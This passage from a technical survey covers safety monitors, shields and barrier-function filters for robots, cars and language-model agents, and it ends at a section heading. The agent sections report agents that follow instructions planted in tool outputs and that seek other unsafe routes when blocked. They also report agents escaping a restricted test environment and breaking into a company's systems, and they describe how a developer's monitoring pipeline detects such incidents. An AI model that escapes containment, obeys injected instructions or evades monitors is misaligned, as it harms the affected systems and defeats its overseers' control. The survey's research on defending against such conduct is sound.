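The learned monitors can have hundreds of states, too many for an engineer to check by reading. When the monitors were free to raise an alarm or not on traces with a risk between 0.1 and 0.35, they had between a fifth and a half as many states, and learning was much faster on several models.

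### An alarm needs a safe way out

On the icy road, the correct monitor raises its alarm when the car is more likely off the road than on it, and by then it is usually too late to brake. This timing follows from the definition of state risk, which was 1 for a car off the road and 0 for any other.

An earlier alarm requires a state risk that accounts for future states, such as the probability that the car will be off the road one step later. This probability is 0.1 on a dry stretch, 0.25 on ice and 1 off the road. After a single icy reading, the trace risk is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325, which is above the threshold of 0.25. The monitor therefore raises the alarm one reading earlier, when the car is still on the road with probability 0.9. It still cannot warn a car in time if the car slides off directly from a dry stretch, because the last reading before the accident is "dry" and the risk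 is only 0.1. To prevent those accidents, the car would have to drive more slowly on dry stretches too.

A fallback is a simple action or controller, trusted to be safe, that takes over after an alarm. For the landing aircraft, it is the go-around. The alarm has to come while the fallback still works, so its timing depends on the fallback as well as on the danger. An aircraft that can climb away quickly can wait for more reports about the vehicle than one that climbs slowly. Waiting helps because later reports are more reliable and may show that the runway is clear.

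Lui Sha built the simplex architecture around this idea and described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system. It may perform very well but is too complicated to verify, so a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe. The system therefore stays safe even if the complex controller contains errors, as long as the switch and the simple controller work.

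If the state is visible, the switch only has to check whether the next state could lie outside that set. With partial observation, it has to decide from readings. One solution is to hand over as soon as any possible state lies outside the set, but this is as overcautious as a support-based shield. Another is to use trace risk and define *r*(*s*) as the probability that the fallback fails if it takes over one step later. The switch then hands over when the trace risk becomes too high, though it may still act too late.

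The fallback may also depend on the sensors that caused the alarm. A car whose camera has lost the lane markings cannot safely use a fallback that steers by the same markings. A go-around avoids this problem because the aircraft can climb away without knowing where the vehicle is. However, the aircraft burns fuel, rejoins the traffic around the airport and has to land again. If the threshold is too low, the aircraft would go around so often that these drawbacks outweigh the collisions prevented.

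## Robots and cars in continuous space: checking each move before it is made

A landing aircraft can avoid a vehicle on the runway only by going around, but a mobile robot can often avoid an accident with a much smaller correction, such as slowing down or steering slightly to one side. A safety filter is a kind of shield that makes such corrections by checking every movement just before the robot makes it and replacing an unsafe movement with the nearest safe one. The shields in the grid worlds relied on a stored set of belief supports. A safety filter evaluates a formula instead, because there are infinitely many supports when positions and speeds vary continuously.

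### A speed limit that falls with distance

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor that ends in a staircase 10 metres from its starting point. Its position is *x*, and it controls its speed *u* directly. A barrier function *h* is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For this robot, the distance to the staircase works: *h*(*x*) = 10 − *x*. The barrier condition limits how quickly *h* may fall:

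$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\gamma\,h$$

Driving forward lowers *h* at the rate *u*, so with γ = 1 per second the condition becomes *u* ≤ 10 − *x*. The robot may drive at up to 4 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the stairs, but only 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away. The limit reaches zero at the edge, so the robot never goes over. A heavier robot cannot change its speed instantly, so its barrier function has to include speed as well as position. Finding a valid function for a complicated machine can be difficult.

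The filter takes the speed *u*ₚ that the robot's planner proposes and solves

$$\min_u\ (u-u_p)^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

If the planner proposes 3 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter lowers the speed to 1 metre per second, but it leaves a proposal of 0.5 unchanged. For many robots the condition is linear in the control, so a computer can calculate the filter's output many times per second.

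### From the position to the belief

With partial observation, the robot cannot calculate 10 − *x*. Suppose its belief about *x* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A barrier function for the belief subtracts a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty:

$$h_b = 10-\mu-k\sigma$$

Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, choose *k* so that the position averaged over the worst cases is still short of the stairs. For a risk level of 1%, they average over the worst 1% of cases, which gives *k* = 2.67. This is stricter than a 1% limit on the probability of being over the edge, although they write that the two are equivalent. The 1% limit needs only *k* = 2.33, and *k* = 2.67 leaves a probability of 0.4%.

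If the mean is 8 metres and the standard deviation is 0.5, then *h*_b is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, and the speed limit falls from 2 metres per second to 0.67. Uncertainty also grows while the robot waits for its next reading. If the standard deviation grows by 0.1 metres per second, the 1.33-metre margin grows by 0.27 metres per second, which lowers the speed limit to 0.40 metres per second.

Between readings the belief changes smoothly and the filter can keep *h*_b above zero, but each reading makes the belief jump. Suppose the mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so *h*_b is 0.17. A reading then moves the mean to 9 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.4. The position estimate is now more precise, but *h*_b has dropped to −0.07. No choice of speed at the moment of the reading could have prevented this. As with the trace risks in the first section, the risk before a reading is the average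 of the risks after it. If a filter holds the risk exactly at its limit, the risk will therefore exceed the limit after some readings, unless the readings carry no information. An extra margin makes such jumps out of the safe set less likely, and Walia and colleagues restate formulas for how large it must be.

Their own contribution concerns sensors whose errors depend on the state, such as camera-based networks. They model part of the error as proportional to the measured quantity and give less weight to readings where the error is large. They report that in two simulations, one of a robot on a line and one of a robot in a plane, the robot was safer and less restricted than with a fixed error model.

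### A limit at each instant and a limit for the mission

A filter that limits the risk to 1% at every instant does not limit the risk of the whole trip to 1%. If the robot faces an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

Without independence between steps, the share of runs that fail at some step can be anything from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the same runs fail at every step, and 100% if a different 1% fails at each step.

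A designer who wants a mission risk of at most 1% can divide it among the steps, allowing 0.01% at each. This works even if the steps depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For the robot in the corridor, making the limit a hundred times stricter adds only 65 centimetres to the margin, which grows from 1.33 to 1.98 metres. However, the calculation assumes that the normal distribution holds far out in its tail, where there is hardly any data to test it.

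A limit at each reading also ignores the time in between, when the robot could enter a forbidden area and leave it again.

### Keeping most of the particles safe

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, built a filter that covers the time between readings and does not need a normal distribution. It represents the belief by particles and records the lowest value of *h* for each particle since the last reading. It then ranks the particles by this value and applies the barrier condition to all but the most dangerous few. With 1,000 particles and a 1% limit on risk, the chosen movement must be safe for 991 of them. Conformal prediction, the calibration method used for the taxiing aircraft, then guarantees that, with probability at least 99%, the robot stays safe until the next reading.

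For a mission with *M* readings and a risk limit of δ per interval, the paper multiplies the safety probabilities of the intervals, which gives a probability of at least (1 − δ)*ᴹ* that the whole mission is safe. To keep the mission risk to 1% over 100 readings, δ must be about 0.01%. The paper's printed formula for this step is wrong, as it would allow 4.5% per interval and so a mission risk of 99%. A limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 particles, and with exactly that number the movement must be safe for all of them.

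The bound rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true for a finite number of particles. The second is that a belief that meets the limit before a reading still meets it afterwards. This cannot hold in general, for the reason given above, although Vahs and colleagues saw no violation in their tests.

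A robot that knows little about its position may have no safe way to the goal, and a filter alone will keep it safe but won't get it there. Vahs and colleagues therefore added a second component, trained by reinforcement learning to seek informative readings. They tested the combinations on two simulated tasks, with 100 runs each. In Lightdark, the robot moves along a line and gets its best readings right next to the forbidden area. In Antenna, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. The table shows the percentages of runs that reached the goal, that stayed safe, and that did both.

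| Controller | Lightdark: goal / safe / both | Antenna: goal / safe / both |
|---|---|---|
| Steers by the average position | 51 / 100 / 51 | 53 / 37 / 33 |
| The same with the safety filter | 51 / 100 / 51 | 5 / 98 / 5 |
| The same with information gathering | 100 / 3 / 3 | 97 / 41 / 40 |
| The same with both | 99 / 100 / 99 | 95 / 98 / 95 |

On Antenna, the filter alone prevented nearly all accidents, but it also kept nearly all runs from reaching the goal. Two planners that handle safety, progress and information in a single search reached the goal safely in at most 56% of Lightdark runs and never on Antenna. Their results depended heavily on the length of the planning step. On Lightdark, one of them reached the goal in 90% of runs with one-second steps but stayed safe in only 35%. With steps of a tenth of a second, it reached the goal in 66% and stayed safe in 79%. Vahs and colleagues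 conclude that the safety check should run more often than the rest of the planning.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With a limit of 99% per interval, the guaranteed chance of staying safe over 50 readings is only 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. In a third task, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and the researchers had to lower the limit to 90% per interval because the robot otherwise would not move. The guaranteed chance of staying safe for a ten-second run with 50 readings is then about half a percent, but the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs at the best settings.

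The method was also tested on a real robot that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The robot located itself by bumping into walls, used 8,000 particles and ran the safety filter 50 times per second. The paper describes three successful runs, too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Safety on average

Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, consider a robot that moves in discrete steps. Normally distributed noise could push it any distance, so no move is certain to be safe. They therefore require the expected value of the barrier function *h* after the next step to be at least a fixed fraction α of its present value, plus or minus a constant.

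Calculating this expectation exactly is usually too slow for a filter, so the filter instead uses the value of *h* at the predicted position, minus a correction for the noise. The correction depends on how sharply *h* can curve, because noise lowers the average most where *h* bends downwards.

The condition applies to the estimated state, which comes from a Kalman filter, the standard method for updating a normally distributed belief in a linear system. The barrier function for the estimate includes a margin for the estimation error. The true state is then safe for the whole mission unless the estimate crosses its boundary or the error exceeds the margin at some point, so the failure probability is at most the sum of these two probabilities. In the simplest case, with the constant at zero and the robot starting at the safest possible point, the probability that the estimate stays safe for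 *K* steps is at least α*ᴷ*. This bound falls with every step, as it does for the particles, and with α = 0.99 it is 37% after 100 steps.

In simulations, the researchers tuned their filter and an earlier one by Kishida to the same measured safety and compared computing times. When the safe region was an ellipse, the new filter took about 45 to 60 milliseconds and the older one about 3 to 5 seconds. When it was a half-plane, the older one was slightly faster. The theorem requires *h* to have an upper limit, so it does not cover the half-plane test, where *h* is the distance from a straight line and has no limit. For the half-plane, the new filter at typical settings kept the system safe in 76% of runs, compared with 5% for a filter that ignored the noise. For the ellipse, the figures were 80% and 0%.

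### Calibrating on whole trips

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, avoid the accumulation of risk by treating a whole trip as one sample. They run the robot 500 times in conditions where they can record its true state, and note the largest estimation error in each run. The 476th smallest of these 500 errors is 0.0742. If the next trip resembles the calibration trips, its error stays below this value at every sampling time with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds even if the error at one moment depends on the error at the last, which matters for a sensor that repeats its mistakes, as in the fog at the lane.

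The rest of the method enlarges every obstacle by the error bound and computes a value function in advance. For each estimated state and time, this function gives the smallest safety margin over the rest of the trip if the robot steers as well as possible against the worst possible disturbances. A filter then uses the function as its barrier function. The robot's true state avoids every obstacle for the whole trip with probability at least 95%.

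This guarantee also needs correct bounds on the noise and on how fast the error can grow between samples. In the simulation, each of two position readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, so their combined error can reach 0.141, but the noise bound is set to 0.1315, which seems to come from data rather than the worst case.

A new error bound can change where the robot goes, as with the conformal shield on the taxiway, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the bound settles. Their only example is a robot passing between round obstacles for five seconds. The controller does not affect the estimation error in this example, so it does not test whether repeating the calibration works in harder cases.

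| | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vahs and colleagues | Independent particles; readings never push the belief past the limit | Safe for *M* intervals with probability (1 − δ)*ᴹ* | Simulated tasks and a floating robot |
| Zhao and colleagues | Linear system, normal noise, barrier function with an upper limit | Bound on failure within *K* steps, weaker for larger *K* | Simulations, 100 runs per setting |
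| Jahanshahi and Chen | Bounded noise; calibration trips with known true states | Safe for the whole trip with probability 1 − α | One simulated obstacle course |

Calibrating on whole trips gives the most useful guarantee for a short, repetitive job that engineers can rehearse in a laboratory with accurate tracking cameras. It becomes impractical for machines with many state variables, because the computation needed to find the value function on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. The particle filter handles irregularly shaped beliefs better, such as "next to one of these two walls".

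### One certificate for verification and synthesis

A barrier function is one kind of certificate, which is a function whose easily checked properties prove that a system stays safe. Suppose an engineer has written a controller for the corridor that drives at *u* = 0.5(10 − *x*). Since *u* ≤ 10 − *x* everywhere, the barrier function proves the controller safe without any simulation. This is a verification problem because the policy's parameters are fixed. It becomes a synthesis problem if the engineer leaves them free, for example by replacing 0.5 with an unknown *c*. The inequality then holds for every *c* up to 1, so any of those values gives a safe controller.

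Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, use certificates to verify POMDPs with finitely many states. They treat the belief as the state of a new system, which jumps after every action and reading. Their certificate *B*(*t*, *b*), which has the opposite sign to *h*, must be negative at the initial belief. At a chosen time τ, it must be positive at every belief that gives the unsafe states a probability above λ. It must also never increase from one step to the next, whatever the reading. It therefore stays negative, so no sequence of readings leads to a forbidden belief at τ.

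This limits the risk on every trace, which is stricter than limiting the average, but the limit applies to a single instant, not the whole mission. To find *B*, a program searches for polynomials and proves the inequalities by writing the relevant expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative.

If *B* must not increase for any action, the certificate covers every policy. A certificate for one policy only has to cover the actions that policy takes. In that case, Ahmadi and colleagues use a separate function for each region of beliefs in which the policy takes the same action. Their printed conditions do not compare the functions of different regions, so a belief could move from a region where its function is negative into one where that region's function is already positive. Using a single function across all regions closes this gap.

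The method verifies policies but does not search for them. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties*, do both with almost the same program. Their models are MDPs, so the state is fully observable, and the specification concerns how a whole swarm of robots is distributed over a map.

A small example shows how this works. All the robots start in a depot and have to go through a narrow passage to a goal. At each step, a fraction *p* of those in the depot enter the passage, and those in the passage move on to the goal. At least 90% must arrive eventually, and there must never be more than 10% in the passage. Let *d* be the share of robots in the depot and *c* the share in the passage. For *p* = 0.1, a certificate has two parts:

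- The invariant *c* ≤ 0.1 holds at the start and after every step, because the passage next contains 0.1*d*, which is at most 0.1.
- The ranking function *R* = 110*d* + 10*c* falls by 10(*d* + *c*) at each step. This is more than 1 as long as more than 10% of the robots have not arrived.

Since *R* starts at 110 and cannot become negative, the swarm meets its target within 110 steps, though it actually takes only 23. The program verifies a given policy by fixing *p* and searching for the coefficients of the certificate, and it synthesises a policy by searching for *p* as well. Setting *p* to 0.2 would fail because 20% of the robots would enter the passage at the first step.

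The constraints then contain products of unknowns, such as *p* times a coefficient of *R*, which makes them harder to solve. The prototype solved all seven verification tasks and three of five synthesis tasks. It searches only for certificates made of linear expressions, so a failed search does not show that a policy is unsafe.

Extending this to POMDPs would not be straightforward. Once the policy of an MDP is fixed, the initial distribution over states determines the distribution at every later step. A belief in a POMDP also depends on the sensor readings, so a certificate has to hold for every possible sequence of readings.

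### A street behind a parked van

A driverless car waits to cross a street, and a parked van blocks its view to the left. A calculation with particles would have to start from a guess, because nobody knows the probability that another car is approaching behind the van. Online verification instead computes the set of all places that other traffic could reach, much as a belief support contains every possible state, and compares this set with the car's plan.

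*Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey, contrasts online checking with verification before deployment, which can examine only certain classes of situation. An online check only has to cover the current situation, but it must finish before the car moves. In this report's terms, the online check is a shield with a built-in fallback.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a design in which every planned movement comes with a second, fail-safe one. A pair passes the check if the space the car would occupy on the fail-safe path never overlaps the space that other road users could occupy in the worst case. The car can then carry out the first part of its plan while it prepares the next plan. If the next plan fails the check, the car follows the fail-safe path that has already passed.

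Suppose the sensor is in the car's front bumper, half a metre behind the line where moving traffic begins. The near corner of the van is 5 metres to the left, level with that line, and approaching cars drive 1.5 metres beyond it. The sensor can see 20 metres up the street. A car could be hidden just beyond that point, and at 50 kilometres per hour it would arrive in 1.4 seconds. Crossing takes 3 seconds, and stopping halfway would leave the car in the path of traffic, so the check rejects the crossing.

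The check accepts a slow movement forward. At half a metre per second, the car covers 10 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds before the next check and needs another 3 centimetres to brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it can stop behind the line if it starts at least 13 centimetres away. Moving forward by 30 centimetres extends the view to 42.5 metres, because the sensor can see past the van's corner at a flatter angle. A hidden car at 50 kilometres per hour would now take 3.06 seconds to arrive. If the visible part of the street is empty, the check accepts the crossing.

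The guarantee depends on hidden drivers keeping to the assumed speed limit. A hidden driver doing 70 kilometres per hour could arrive in 2.2 seconds, while the car is still crossing. If the check allows for 100 kilometres per hour, the car needs to see 83 metres, which would require its sensor to be within 10 centimetres of the line. The car cannot get that close at its present creeping speed, so it would have to creep more slowly or keep waiting.

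### Whether worst-case sets make a car too timid

Critics object that a car which prepares for everything hidden traffic could do will often not move at all. A hesitant car also holds up the traffic behind it. The worst-case set of positions that hidden traffic could occupy grows quickly with time. After 3 seconds, a single hidden car could be anywhere along more than 40 metres of street.

One reply is to exclude behaviour that traffic rules forbid. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) does this and aims for what it calls legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the rules. In tests on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe plans, even with a planner that ignored all other traffic. Koschi and Althoff extended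 the sets to hidden traffic in 2021. Legal safety lets the car move more freely, but it offers less protection against drivers who break the rules, and they cause many accidents. An operator could allow for moderate speeding by other drivers, but the car would then wait longer.

*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues against requiring a single path to be safe whatever happens. The car will soon see more and can react, so it needs only a strategy with a safe response to each possible observation. In the van example, a fixed plan to drive through the junction fails the check at the start, but a strategy of creeping forward, then crossing if the street is empty and stopping if it isn't, passes. A check that considers only fixed lists of actions, rather than policies that use observations, loses much of the benefit the sensors could provide.

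Remembering earlier observations can also shrink the sets. Suppose a van hides 10 metres in the middle of a street and the car can see the road at both ends of that stretch. Anything driving through it at 5 metres per second or more reappears within 2 seconds. If the car sees nothing enter or leave for 2 seconds, any vehicle still hidden there must be slower or stationary. The car must still allow for that vehicle pulling out, but not for one coming past the van at full speed.

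## Software agents built on language models: assurance without a model

In a software agent, a large language model (LLM) takes a request and generates a tool call, such as running a program, editing a file or sending an email. The tool's output is added to the model's input, and the model generates the next call. An autonomous car can calculate where traffic hidden by a parked van might be, because physics limits how far a vehicle can travel in a given time, but no comparable law limits what a software agent might do next.

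The agent observes only part of its environment. For example, it can send a report to a mailing list without information about who is on the list. A monitor outside the agent observes the tool calls and the text, but not the computation inside the language model, and not every effect of a call. If the agent runs a script, the monitor may observe the script's output but not which files the script changed.

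The methods in the earlier sections are hard to apply to these agents. There is no agreed list of states for a company's files, mailboxes and accounts, and the transition probabilities are unknown and vary with the wording of the request. The policy is a network with billions of parameters that takes long texts as input. Păsăreanu and colleagues could replace TaxiNet with a small table of errors because its estimates fell into 15 combinations of position and heading, but a language model's output can be any text. Most published work therefore concerns runtime monitoring.

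### Rules checked before each tool call

The simplest monitor compares each proposed call with a list of rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing these rules, each of which names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. Such a monitor is a shield whose forbidden actions are specified by a person instead of computed from a model.

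Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The paper reports over 90%, which is consistent with excluding two kinds of instruction for which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Because all the instructions were risky, the test does not measure how often the rules raise false alarms in ordinary programming.

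In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not listed as safe to wet, covered 96 of 250 dangerous tasks. Checking a rule's condition took one to three milliseconds, and a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds.

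The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that rules can express dangers their authors already know. In a harder test, a language model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules protected only the configuration files named in the examples, and one banned all pouring, including watering a plant. In the household cases, the paper gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of dangerous cases they stopped, but it also reports a recall of 70.96%. If the recall is right, the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous cases.

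### Rules with a memory

Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak data. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that checking only the current call may miss such connections. The monitor therefore needs a record of earlier calls, and someone has to decide what that record should include.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies a gate can enforce if it must allow or block each call before the call takes effect. Such a gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because it can store the amount already sent to that recipient that day. If the limit is $1,000 and the agent has sent $700, the gate blocks a further $400. No gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without also blocking some payments that would have been confirmed. The gate must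 decide before it can be determined whether the confirmation will come, and it cannot reverse the payment afterwards.

The transfer limit holds however the agent behaves, as long as the transfers are recorded correctly. Similarly, a belief-support shield holds whatever the probabilities are. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. If the record of an email omits the recipient, no rule can distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a stranger.

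Other rules depend on meaning. Enforcing "Never email personal data to outsiders" requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and the judge is usually another language model. Ray scored 23 such judges on 132 short instructions and used conformal calibration to limit missed violations. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything, mainly because there was too little data. However good the judge is, certifying 5% requires at least 19 violations in the calibration half, and there were only 35 violations to split between calibration and testing. With a limit of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

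### Learning a Markov chain from past runs

A rule that reacts only when a violation is imminent may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) aims to predict violations several steps ahead. The system, first released as Pro2Guard, describes the agent's situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household agent that must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state.

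The program counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 0.168. The model checker PRISM then computes, for every state, the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

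The result resembles trace risk, but the monitor treats the answers as the complete state, so it has no belief to update. If no question covers a second pot on the stove, the pot cannot affect the estimate.

Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs of a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
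| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents almost all unsafe runs but reduces the number of completed tasks by more than four fifths. Warning the agent preserves 80% of the completed tasks and prevents about two thirds of the unsafe runs. A check takes 5 to 28 milliseconds for models with up to 16 states if the program computes the probabilities in advance, and about 430 milliseconds otherwise.

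The method was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. With θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of every violation, but in three of seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. In one of those it came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the 0.1 seconds or so that a single check takes. With θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. With θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

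### Predicting data leaks in office tasks

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that handle files and email. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules use these facts to assign one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Taking an irreversible network action after reading sensitive data counts as a violation.

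They estimated the transition probabilities from simulated runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. From the mild level, the agent stays there with probability 0.74, moves to elevated with probability 0.13 and goes straight to violated with probability 0.13. From elevated, the probability of a violation at the next step is 0.07. The probability of a violation within two steps of mild is therefore

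$$0.13+0.74\times0.13+0.13\times0.07\approx0.235.$$

The five-step risk is 46% from the mild level but only 30% from the critical level, which makes the worse level look safer. This happens because mild states occur disproportionately in tasks with a lot of external communication. The state omits the type of task, just as the pooled TaxiNet model omitted the light. With a separate chain for each type of task, the five-step risk from the mild level is 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging.

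On 72 test runs, the monitor with separate chains detected 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs. Each check took less than a microsecond. A language model that judged one step at a time detected 53% of violations, raised false alarms on 38% of safe runs, and took 588 milliseconds per step.

The monitor's accuracy is less impressive next to the number of violations in each type of task.

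| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

Over all 357 runs, a monitor that ignored what the agent did and raised an alarm on every run of the first two task types would detect 180 of 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The Markov monitor's rates are about the same, at 95% and 12%. The tests therefore do not show that the chain improves on knowing the task type, except perhaps in choosing when to raise the alarm.

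The labels that the monitor predicts are also a crude measure of actual leaks. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that their classifier cannot read the body of an email, so an agent that removed all the personal details before sending a summary may still count as having leaked them.

### What a learned chain guarantees

A chain learned from enough runs can have a statistical guarantee. Wang, Wei and colleagues give the number of runs needed to be 95% confident that the computed probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. Each driving model needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Each household model needs between 530 and about 100,000 for a stronger guarantee that covers a wider range of safety properties. Their experiments used 30, so the monitors they tested had no such guarantee. Even with the guarantee, the true probability could be 0.8 when the computed one is 0.9.

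The guarantee also holds only if the chosen states contain everything relevant to predicting the next state. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover errors from a poor choice of states. In the office tasks, the current level alone predicted the next one correctly 75% of the time, and adding the two previous levels raised this to 84%, so the current level omits relevant information.

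The learned probabilities describe one agent doing one mix of tasks. In the notation of the first section, the chain approximates *M*^σ, so a new language model, prompt or tool can invalidate it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, note that military staffs buy models as finished components, which vendors change on their own schedule. After each change, the old runs are no longer samples from the system in use. Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar behaviour in 19 runs with a second model, Claude Haiku, but 19 runs are too few to show that a chain learned with one model is valid for another. A transfer limit, by contrast, needs no new data after such a change.

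### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Even if the model and the tasks stay the same, the monitor changes the agent's behaviour. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a monitor. When a gate blocks their first unsafe action, one stops and the other tries a different unsafe action. An evaluator could not tell them apart from recordings of unmonitored runs, however many there were.

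Deciding when to block is then a POMDP in which the gate chooses the actions and the agent is part of the environment. Ray solved a small two-step example in which a blocked agent may try again. For the same 5% limit on risk, the expected penalty for interventions was 0.55 for a gate that used the whole history, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

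He also reran a real agent with a gate, on tasks where some tool outputs contained planted instructions. In 949 runs, the gate reduced the number where the agent followed those instructions from 45 to 4. But it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 failures happened only without the gate and 5 only with it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that agents sometimes find another unsafe route after being blocked.

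Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark in which forbidden actions silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. Blocking these actions before they ran raised the success rate.

### Monitoring as one layer of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI discussed safety cases when it published training guidelines in September 2026. That July, its agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

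OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning and combine containment and monitoring with training for intended behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. After deployment, the model's own alignment and system-level controls become more important.

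A developer can observe more of its own model than an outside monitor can. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system whose first stage looks for suspicious patterns in the network's internal activity and, by design, produces many false alarms. A language model reviews whatever this stage flags, and an investigating agent examines the cases that still look suspicious. The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the first stage passed, which makes it possible to estimate how much that stage misses. If the reviewer finds three real problems in this sample, the first stage has probably let through about 60. Activity from the most advanced training runs goes straight to the reviewer.

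The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system, which would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The designers already knew about this incident, so the replay does not show how often the system would detect new ones. In September, the monitoring flagged another agent incident, involving unauthorised internet access, within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That may be fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes hours. An agent can send a confidential file in seconds, so preventing that still requires a check before the call.

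## Why synthesis and checking grew up as separate traditions

Several tools in the earlier sections use one approach as part of another. PAYNT calls a model checker while it searches for a controller, and van der Maas and Junges use PAYNT to check a monitor. Such combinations came late. For decades, researchers in one tradition computed policies, first in operations research and control engineering and later in AI planning and reinforcement learning. Researchers in the other took a system as given and checked it, either before deployment (model checking) or during operation (runtime verification, which means monitoring a run against a formal specification).

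Both traditions work with MDPs, but *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning* (Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) states that the two developed new methods largely independently. The literature documents this separation better than its causes, so most explanations are inferences from the history and from how the methods work.

### Policies with the lowest expected cost

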